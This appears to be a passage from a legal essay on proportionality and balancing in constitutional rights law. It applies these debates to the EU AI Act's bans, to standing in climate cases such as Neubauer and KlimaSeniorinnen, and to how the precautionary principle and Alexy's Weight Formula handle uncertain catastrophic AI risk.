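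This works well until the last question. Möller illustrates the difficulty with *Hatton v. United Kingdom*, a case about night flights that disturbed people living near Heathrow. A court can describe how badly the residents sleep and how much the flights earn. But to explain why one outweighs the other, it would need a general moral theory of balancing, and as far as Möller knew in 2012, nobody had developed one. Judges therefore have to rely partly on intuition, and he concedes that the word "impressionistic" is true "in a way". He would still keep the test, because people who reasoned without it would have to rely on intuition too. That seems right, but it means the test gives least help at the step where most cases are decided. A judge who admits to relying on intuition can also be asked why that intuition should override parliament's.

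Webber would give parliament a larger role in defining rights. In *The Negotiable Constitution* (2009), he argues that bills of rights are deliberately abstract, and that the legislature should complete them by specifying what each right requires. On this view, a libel law helps define what the right to free expression covers rather than infringing it, and a later parliament may reopen the question. Under proportionality, a right initially covers nearly everything but is overridden whenever something else weighs more, so having a right guarantees little more than that it will be weighed. Both approaches leave rights negotiable, but Webber wants the negotiation to take place in politics.

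Webber argues, in part, that when two laws differ on several criteria, "reason cannot determine the choice" between them. Möller objects that almost every policy involves several criteria, so almost any law would be as good as any other and courts would have almost nothing left to review. Webber could defend a large role for parliament without making such a sweeping claim. But his approach offers little protection against a parliament that specifies a right badly. Austria's criminal code already prohibited disparaging religious teachings, so a court that deferred to the legislature would have upheld the seizure in Innsbruck too.

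### Urbina's dilemma

Urbina argues in *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017) that the proportionality test cannot be fixed, because every version of it has one of two flaws.

In the first version, balancing means choosing the option that realises the most value overall. Urbina, who attributes this view to Alexy among others, thinks it faces the problem of incommensurability and also misunderstands what rights are for. He argues that rights concern justice, which is about who is entitled to what rather than how to produce the most value.

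Stacey's *The Rule of Law Sold Short* discusses an example from the Israeli judge Aharon Barak in which the only way to stop someone stealing apples is to shoot them. Shooting is then suitable and necessary, and only the balancing step forbids it. A court that dropped balancing would need some other rule to protect the thief. Urbina could say that the thief is entitled not to be shot over apples, whatever the total value of a society without theft.

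In the second version, Möller's, balancing is open moral reasoning. As Stacey notes, Urbina accepts that this avoids both the problem of incommensurability and the charge of missing the moral point. But he thinks it leaves judges without legal direction. He imagines shipwrecked people who choose one of the group as judge. She knows no law but wants to be just. Nobody can predict which considerations she will treat as relevant or how she will decide. She has wide discretion, other survivors may try to influence her, and the losing side may reasonably ask what gives her opinion authority.

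Urbina would give judges legal categories to apply. The law would define each right narrowly, and within that definition no competing interest could override the right. He takes American constitutional law as a partial model. In free-speech cases, classifying a rule as "viewpoint discrimination" or speech as "fighting words" can determine which test the court applies or how the case comes out.

Mathews replies that real judges, unlike castaways, have a constitutional text and precedents to guide them. Stacey adds that many constitutions state the values a limit on rights must respect. South Africa's, for example, requires limits to be acceptable in an open and democratic society based on human dignity, equality and freedom. Such phrases constrain judges only loosely, and two judges could easily cite the same one for opposite results.

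Mathews's stronger objection to the alternative is that courts would have to invent the categories themselves. Tax judges can follow categories because a legislature has written a detailed tax code, but constitutions usually guarantee something as broad as "freedom of expression". Courts would also add exceptions as new cases arose, and Mathews doubts that rules constrain judges much when judges write and maintain them.

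According to Stacey, deciding what a narrow, absolute right covers also requires weighing the interests it will protect against those it will leave out. Urbina concedes that specifying rights takes "some open-ended moral and political reasoning". Stacey concludes that either Urbina's method is as unpredictable as the one he rejects, or both are compatible with the rule of law.

This conclusion is too strong. A court that reasons freely once and then follows the resulting rule is more predictable in later cases than one that reasons freely in every case. Whether Urbina's approach makes courts more predictable therefore depends on how often judges change the rule, which brings the argument back to Mathews.

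### The bans in the AI Act

Mathews's objection has less force against Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the banned practices, because a legislature wrote the categories. The Act bans using AI to infer emotions from facial expressions in workplaces and education, so an employee whose company does this doesn't have to prove that the harm to privacy outweighs the company's interest in a productive workforce.

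Stacey's objection does apply. The ban has an exception for medical and safety purposes, so the lawmakers must have thought that these sometimes justify reading people's emotions and that productivity never does. Their reasons, according to the Act's recitals, include doubts about the science behind emotion recognition, the intrusiveness of the systems, and the unequal power of employers and employees. They weighed these considerations in advance and in effect made productivity an excluded reason, although they did not use the term.

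As with the gay soldiers, an employer may try to present the excluded reason as an accepted one, for instance by describing the monitoring of bored employees as a safety measure. In its 2025 guidelines on the bans, the European Commission tries to prevent this by reading the exception narrowly. It takes safety to mean protecting life and health, not property against theft. A system that checks employees for signs of burnout would also remain banned.

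The bans differ in how much weighing they leave for later:

| Banned practice | Exception or condition | Weighing left for the individual case |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases | None | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons | Little, once it is clear what counts as such a reason |
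| Social scoring | Banned if it leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate, or in an unrelated context | Sometimes whether the treatment was disproportionate |
| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Allowed for certain searches for victims, serious threats and suspects of listed crimes | Whether each use is necessary and proportionate |

Only some of the bans therefore fit Czarnocki's point that the legislature has already struck the balance. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use of live facial recognition in advance, and may do so only if the use is necessary and proportionate. Lawmakers excluded most reasons for using the technology and left the rest to the ordinary proportionality test. This combination is closer to Möller's version of proportionality than to Urbina's absolute rights.

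Categories also create odd boundaries. The ban on emotion recognition protects a cashier but not the customer. The ban on facial recognition covers live identification, while searches of recorded footage fall under the milder rules for high-risk systems. Yet someone identified from a recording of a protest may lose about as much privacy as someone identified during it. A court that weighed each case could consider that similarity, but the police and the protesters would find it harder to know the law beforehand.

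### When companies weigh other people's rights

For high-risk systems, the AI Act relies on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, to manage risk. When these requirements begin to apply, the provider will have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", initially by the provider itself.

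Critics often complain that balancing in AI regulation lets companies weigh other people's rights against their own profit. For example, a company's hiring software might wrongly reject some qualified applicants with disabilities. More testing would reduce the errors but delay the product by six months. If the company takes a generous view of how many errors are acceptable, it can release the product sooner, but more qualified applicants will be wrongly rejected. The company has a stake in this decision, whereas the shipwrecked judge in Urbina's example had no stake in the disputes she decided.

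The text of the Act is stricter than the complaint suggests. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", and does not mention profitability. Providers must also document their risk management, and regulators can inspect the documentation. But the Act doesn't define an acceptable risk to a right, and for most stand-alone high-risk systems the provider checks its own compliance before the product goes on sale. A company could therefore let cost influence its judgment without listing it as a reason.

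The critics' proposals would help here even if they fail as a general theory of constitutional rights. Following Tsakyrakis, lawmakers could provide that a provider's savings never make a discriminatory error acceptable. Following Webber or Urbina, they could set the limit themselves, for example as a maximum difference in error rates between groups of applicants. Outsiders could check compliance with either rule more easily than they could check a company's claim that it had balanced all the relevant considerations. An error-rate limit would require difficult choices about which groups and errors to compare, but lawmakers would make those choices instead of the company selling the software.

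### Definitional balancing and red lines

A limit of this kind is an example of definitional balancing, in which someone weighs the competing values once to define a rule, and others then apply the rule without weighing again. The American lawyer Melville Nimmer introduced the term in 1968. His model was *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the US Supreme Court weighed free debate about government against the reputation of public officials. It held that an official can win damages for a false statement about official conduct only if the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Later courts can apply this rule without weighing a particular official's reputation against free debate.

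This is a reasonable compromise between the two camps. Somebody still has to weigh, as Stacey argues, but people can know the rules in advance, as Urbina wants. It also allows a choice of who weighs, which matters more for AI than for most subjects because otherwise the provider often does it. The main drawback is that a rule preserves its makers' judgment even when circumstances change. If emotion recognition became much more reliable, one reason for the ban would weaken, though the imbalance of power at work would remain. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires the Commission to consider once a year whether the list of bans needs changing. Frequent reviews keep the rules up to date, but they also give companies regular opportunities to try to renegotiate them.

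In 2026 the UN's human rights chief called for red lines on AI. In the strictest sense, a red line is a rule with no exceptions, so no benefit can justify crossing it. How much a red line limits balancing depends on its wording. Whoever applies an absolute ban on AI that "violates human dignity" may still have to weigh interests to decide what violates dignity. The AI Act's ban on scraping facial images to build recognition databases is narrower, and a regulator can enforce it by finding out where the images came from.

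## Whether the test can handle diffuse, uncertain or catastrophic harm from AI

Courts developed the proportionality test in disputes where they could describe what each side stood to lose, such as a cigarette maker's trade or a reserve officer's dignity. AI may also cause harms that are spread thinly across society, that nobody can yet prove, or that are far greater than any in those cases. How well courts can apply the test to such harms depends partly on who brings the case.

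A developer may sue the state for restricting its business, and the state then has to justify the restriction at every step of the test. People who fear an AI system may instead sue the state for doing too little about it. They rely on the duty to protect, a state's obligation to guard people's rights against harm from others, such as companies.

Judges review the duty to protect much less strictly, for a reason Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), a climate case usually called *Neubauer*. A right against interference forbids particular conduct, so a court can tell the state what to stop doing, whereas a duty to protect can be met in different ways, and choosing among them is mainly the legislature's job. The court therefore finds a violation only if the state has taken no precautions at all, if its measures are manifestly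 unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the goal.

The gap between the two standards gives legislatures a lot of discretion. A court could uphold an AI law that a developer challenges, but it could also uphold a legislature's decision not to pass that law if the people it would have protected brought a challenge.

### Harm without an identifiable victim

Smuha's *Beyond the individual* (2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm from AI, using the example of a biased facial recognition system. The system causes individual harm when it leads to discrimination against one person of colour, and collective harm when it does this to many. It also causes societal harm, because everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha's other examples are voter manipulation and the use of opaque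 systems in official decisions, which can weaken the rule of law.

People rarely challenge such practices in court. They may not know about the harm or may be unable to prove it, which Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem. Even if they know, the harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a case (the threshold problem). They may also have consented in return for a service they wanted, although the consequences fall on others too (the egocentrism problem). Societal harm tends to appear late and build up from the conduct of many organisations, so it is hard to say who caused it.

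Courts can still balance diffuse harm when the state has acted. In the tobacco case, the German judges counted public health as the aim, though smoking also harms a large and scattered population. Balancing is harder when the state has not acted, because somebody needs standing, the right to bring the case. Smuha would borrow from environmental law, which gives people rights to information, participation and access to courts without proof of individual harm. She also proposes public impact assessments and an independent body to monitor AI's effects on society. The AI Act goes a little way in this direction by letting anyone who suspects an infringement complain to a national authority.

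Climate change raises the same problem of standing, and two leading courts resolved it in nearly opposite ways. In *Neubauer*, the German court let individuals sue even though global warming affects everyone. It held that a person's own rights can be affected even if that person is not affected more than others. But it did not let two environmental associations sue as "advocates of nature".

In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that four women could not sue but their association could. It feared that if everyone at risk from climate change counted as a victim, anybody could use the court to challenge general policy. An individual must therefore show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for personal protection, a threshold the judges called "especially high". An association must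 be lawfully established, be dedicated to defending people's rights against the threat, and have a genuine claim to represent those affected. Its members don't have to qualify as victims. One reason the judges gave for letting associations sue was that the people who will suffer most from climate change have little say in today's decisions.

A digital rights group could make a similar argument about AI. But the judges repeatedly tied their rule to the special features of climate change. The judgment's exact impact was still unclear more than a year later, according to *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law*.

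### What the climate judgments required of the state

In *Neubauer*, the claim under the duty to protect failed. Germany had promised to cut emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, and two studies predicted that its existing measures would cut them by only about 51% or 52%. The judges replied that the government still had time to close the gap. The complainants also wanted a firm 1.5°C limit on warming, but the judges held that how much warming to accept could not be settled by science. They added that the remaining uncertainty gave the legislature more discretion.

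The complainants won on a different argument, about their own future freedom. The German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, which the judges read as a duty to limit warming. Any limit on warming leaves a finite amount of carbon dioxide that the country may still emit, so the more it emits before 2030, the less it may emit afterwards. Because almost everything people do causes some emissions, the state would then have to impose drastic restrictions, which would be proportionate because climate action would by then be so urgent. The judges concluded that the current law already endangered future freedom and so already had to be proportionate. It wasn't, because it did not specify in enough detail how emissions would fall after 2030. The judges gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to correct this.

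This reasoning partly avoids the problem of incommensurability, because the judges compared freedom now with freedom later. However, *Intertemporaler Schutz grundrechtlicher Freiheit* (Behrendt 2024) finds weaknesses in the court's idea of a guarantee of freedom over time.

The German court's reasoning on climate change would also be difficult to apply to AI. A complainant could argue that weak rules today will force the state to take harsher measures later, such as shutting down systems that hospitals and banks have come to depend on. Some choices are irreversible too, since a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. But AI has no equivalent of the carbon budget, which let the judges say that each tonne emitted now left less for later. The German constitution also has no article on AI that would oblige the state to impose those later restrictions.

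The European judges did find that Switzerland had failed to protect people. They gave states little discretion over whether to pursue ambitious climate goals and a lot over how to reach them. Each state must set a date for carbon neutrality, quantify the emissions it will allow until then, set intermediate targets, and keep them up to date. Switzerland had aimed to cut emissions by 20% by 2020 but achieved only about 11%, and it had not quantified the emissions it would still allow.

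The judges could be this specific because states had already committed to carbon neutrality and a scientific body had assessed the danger for decades. No treaty sets a comparable target for AI, so a court would have much more trouble deciding how much risk from AI is too much. It could still require a government to study the risks, publish its findings and consult the public, all of which the European judges also expected in climate policy.

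### Acting before the evidence is complete

The precautionary principle and Alexy's second law conflict when a danger is grave but uncertain and only a severe restriction could prevent it. The precautionary principle lets the state act before the evidence is complete, but the second law requires especially strong evidence for a severe restriction.

In the Weight Formula, this tension favours the developer. Weak evidence reduces the weight given to the danger, while the developer's loss usually counts in full because a company will predictably lose money if it cannot sell its product.

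Separating whether to act from how to act, as the European Commission did in 2000, would help. Precaution could then govern the first decision, and proportionality could govern how strict the measure should be. But if a court applies the Weight Formula to the second decision, uncertainty about the danger still reduces the weight the danger is given, even though that uncertainty was no reason to wait.

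The second law could also be applied to a government's decision not to regulate a danger, since that decision relies on the premise that the danger is small enough to tolerate. If a failure to protect life counts as an interference with the right to life, that premise should need stronger support when more lives are at stake. The usual calculation leaves out this requirement, because it gives less weight to poorly supported warnings but not to poorly supported reassurances.

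EU judges have dealt with uncertainty differently, by requiring a minimum of evidence. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the drug company Pfizer challenged an EU ban on using one of its antibiotics in animal feed. The EU feared that antibiotic resistance would pass from animals to humans (Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002). According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, Pfizer argued among other things that the EU had assessed the risk wrongly and misapplied the precautionary principle. The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, rejected all of its claims.

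The judges held that the EU did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or of how serious its effects would be. But it could not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on scientifically unverified conjecture. *Precautionary Principle* explains that the EU may therefore invoke the principle only after a risk assessment that considers how probable and how serious the harm is. *Neubauer* similarly requires the legislature to take account of "sufficiently reliable indications" that serious or irreversible environmental damage is possible.

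The *Pfizer* rule is workable for AI. A regulator could rely on tests in which a model finds and exploits unknown software flaws, even if nobody has yet used the model in a major attack. A theory about how a future model might behave would need some evidence for its main steps, such as experiments on existing models. Still, *Pfizer* mainly shows when a regulator may act. It does not determine how much an uncertain danger should weigh against a costly restriction.

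### A catastrophe in the Weight Formula

An invented case illustrates the problem. Suppose a government forbids an AI lab to train its next model for two years because the model might cause a disaster that kills millions of people. The ban is a serious interference with the lab's business, and its effect is certain, so the lab's side scores 4 × 1 = 4. The disaster also gets the highest grade, 4. But if the premises behind the prediction are merely not evidently false, the government's side scores only 4 × 1/4 = 1. With equal abstract weights, the result is

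$$\frac{4 \cdot 1}{4 \cdot \frac{1}{4}} = 4$$

This is above 1, so the ban is disproportionate. If the premises were plausible, the result would be 2 and the ban would still fail. If the disaster were certain, the result would be 4/4 = 1, a stalemate. The government could then impose the ban, but the formula would give the deaths of millions the same weight as the lab's lost business.

The scale causes this because it stops at 4. The German judges had already graded the word "cripple" as a serious harm to one officer, which leaves no higher grade for a catastrophe. Alexy does not insist on three grades, however. He writes that their number is "open to the top", though it must not become too high, so a court could add a fourth grade for catastrophes. It would then have to choose a value for it:

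| Value given to a catastrophe | Certain (1) | Plausible (1/2) | Not evidently false (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1: stalemate | 2: ban fails | 4: ban fails |
| 8 | 1/2: ban stands | 1: stalemate | 2: ban fails |
| 16 | 1/4: ban stands | 1/2: ban stands | 1: stalemate |
| 64 | 1/16: ban stands | 1/8: ban stands | 1/4: ban stands |

Doubling the values as before gives 8, and the ban still fails on the weakest evidence, but with a value of 64 it passes easily. The outcome therefore depends on which number is chosen, and Alexy's reason for widening the steps does not show which is right. Petersen's objection to the scale applies here too, with much more at stake.

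One of Alexy's two possible replies uses his finer scale of nine grades, on which the three serious grades are worth 64, 128 and 256. If the ban is graded 64 and the catastrophe 256, even the weakest evidence produces a stalemate, so the government may act. But this result depends on placing the ban in the lowest serious grade.

His other reply is that the right to life has a higher abstract weight than the freedom to do business. If life gets 4 and business gets 1, the original three-grade scale also produces a stalemate. But the result would be the same if the ban were meant to save one person instead of millions, because the calculation doesn't include the number of deaths.

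Giving catastrophes a very high value creates the opposite problem. If the value is 64, a predicted disaster would outweigh any serious interference of equal abstract weight, as long as a court cannot call the prediction evidently false. A government could use such a prediction to justify monitoring every programmer in the country. Anyone who raises the top grade therefore also needs a rule for which predictions can be used in the formula.

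### The collider that might have destroyed the Earth

In 2010, the German Constitutional Court had to deal with a prediction of this kind about the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together and had started up in 2008. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) describes fears that the collider would create small black holes that could consume the Earth, or particles called strangelets that could turn it into a lump of ultra-dense matter. It also discusses a US lawyer who believed that courts must halt such experiments if necessary.

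A German woman tried to have the collider stopped, but the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) dismissed her complaint as inadmissible because she had not substantiated it. The judges, as quoted in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), noted that she could not give a "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen and that scientists overwhelmingly saw no danger.

The judges therefore never had to weigh the end of the world against the freedom of scientific research. The claimant still had to explain how the harm she feared could come about, however large it was. This seems right, since otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by predicting a large enough disaster.

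The decision does not rule out a similar claim about AI. In *Neubauer*, the same court cited the collider order for the point that fundamental rights require protection against environmental damage of "catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions". Scientific opinion on AI is also very different from opinion on the collider, because many AI experts warn of a catastrophe. A complainant who could explain how a particular model might cause one, and support this with test results, would have a much better chance of getting a hearing. But to win, the complainant would still have to show that the state's precautions were absent, plainly unsuitable or far too weak.

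### Does the right to life oblige states to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability but say it is generally agreed to be above zero. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, under which uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. In their view, this principle and the right to life in human rights law together oblige states to regulate AI before the danger materialises.

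This argument gives catastrophic risk a place in human rights law without requiring a victim who has already suffered harm. But international lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle has the status that Druzin and colleagues give it. A probability above zero is also too low a threshold, because hardly anyone can prove that the probability of a disaster is exactly zero. Under *Pfizer*, a regulator needs evidence that goes beyond conjecture even to be allowed to act, and a duty to act should require at least as much. Druzin and colleagues would do better to rely on the specific evidence about AI than on the mere possibility of extinction.

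In the Swiss climate case, the European Court of Human Rights repeated that the right to life applies only to a "real and imminent" risk, which it explained as a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat that is close enough in place and time. The judges interpreted this test in light of the possible irreversibility of climate damage, which would help a claim about extinction. But they could also rely on heatwaves that had already killed tens of thousands of people in Europe. A claim about AI would depend more on forecasts, unless tests or incidents had already demonstrated the danger.

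Even if the duty exists, it may not require much. Druzin and colleagues write that existing regulation deals with narrower problems such as consumer safety and privacy, but the AI Act goes somewhat further. Its recitals list problems of controlling models among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. A European government could point to these rules and say that it has acted. Judges who leave the choice of means to the state would probably not order it to halt the development of a particular kind of model.

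### How closely would EU courts review a ban on a model?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, demand measures to reduce a systemic risk, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer could challenge any of these decisions in the EU courts.

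The judges in Luxembourg would probably not recalculate the balance themselves. In *Pfizer* they looked for a manifest error of assessment, and under the standard described by Mougan and colleagues, a measure fails the balancing step only if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit. The judges could therefore uphold a restriction that fails by 4 to 1 in the Weight Formula if the Commission had evaluated the model properly and its evidence supported a serious concern.

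The Commission's discretion has limits, though. In *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, Leonelli treats the precautionary principle itself as one of them, because a court can use it to check how the EU institutions handle risk. Judges may also examine the facts more closely when the Commission withdraws one company's model than when the EU bans a substance for everyone, as it did in *Pfizer*. For fines, the AI Act gives judges full power to replace the Commission's decision with their own.

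People who wanted the Commission to restrict a model would find it much harder to sue than the developer would. A developer can challenge a decision addressed to it, but other people usually have to show that an EU measure affects them differently from everyone else. This rule makes it harder for any one person to sue when a model endangers many people equally. The General Court applied it in 2019 when it dismissed a climate case, *Carvalho*, but the German judges in *Neubauer* expressly declined to impose the same requirement.
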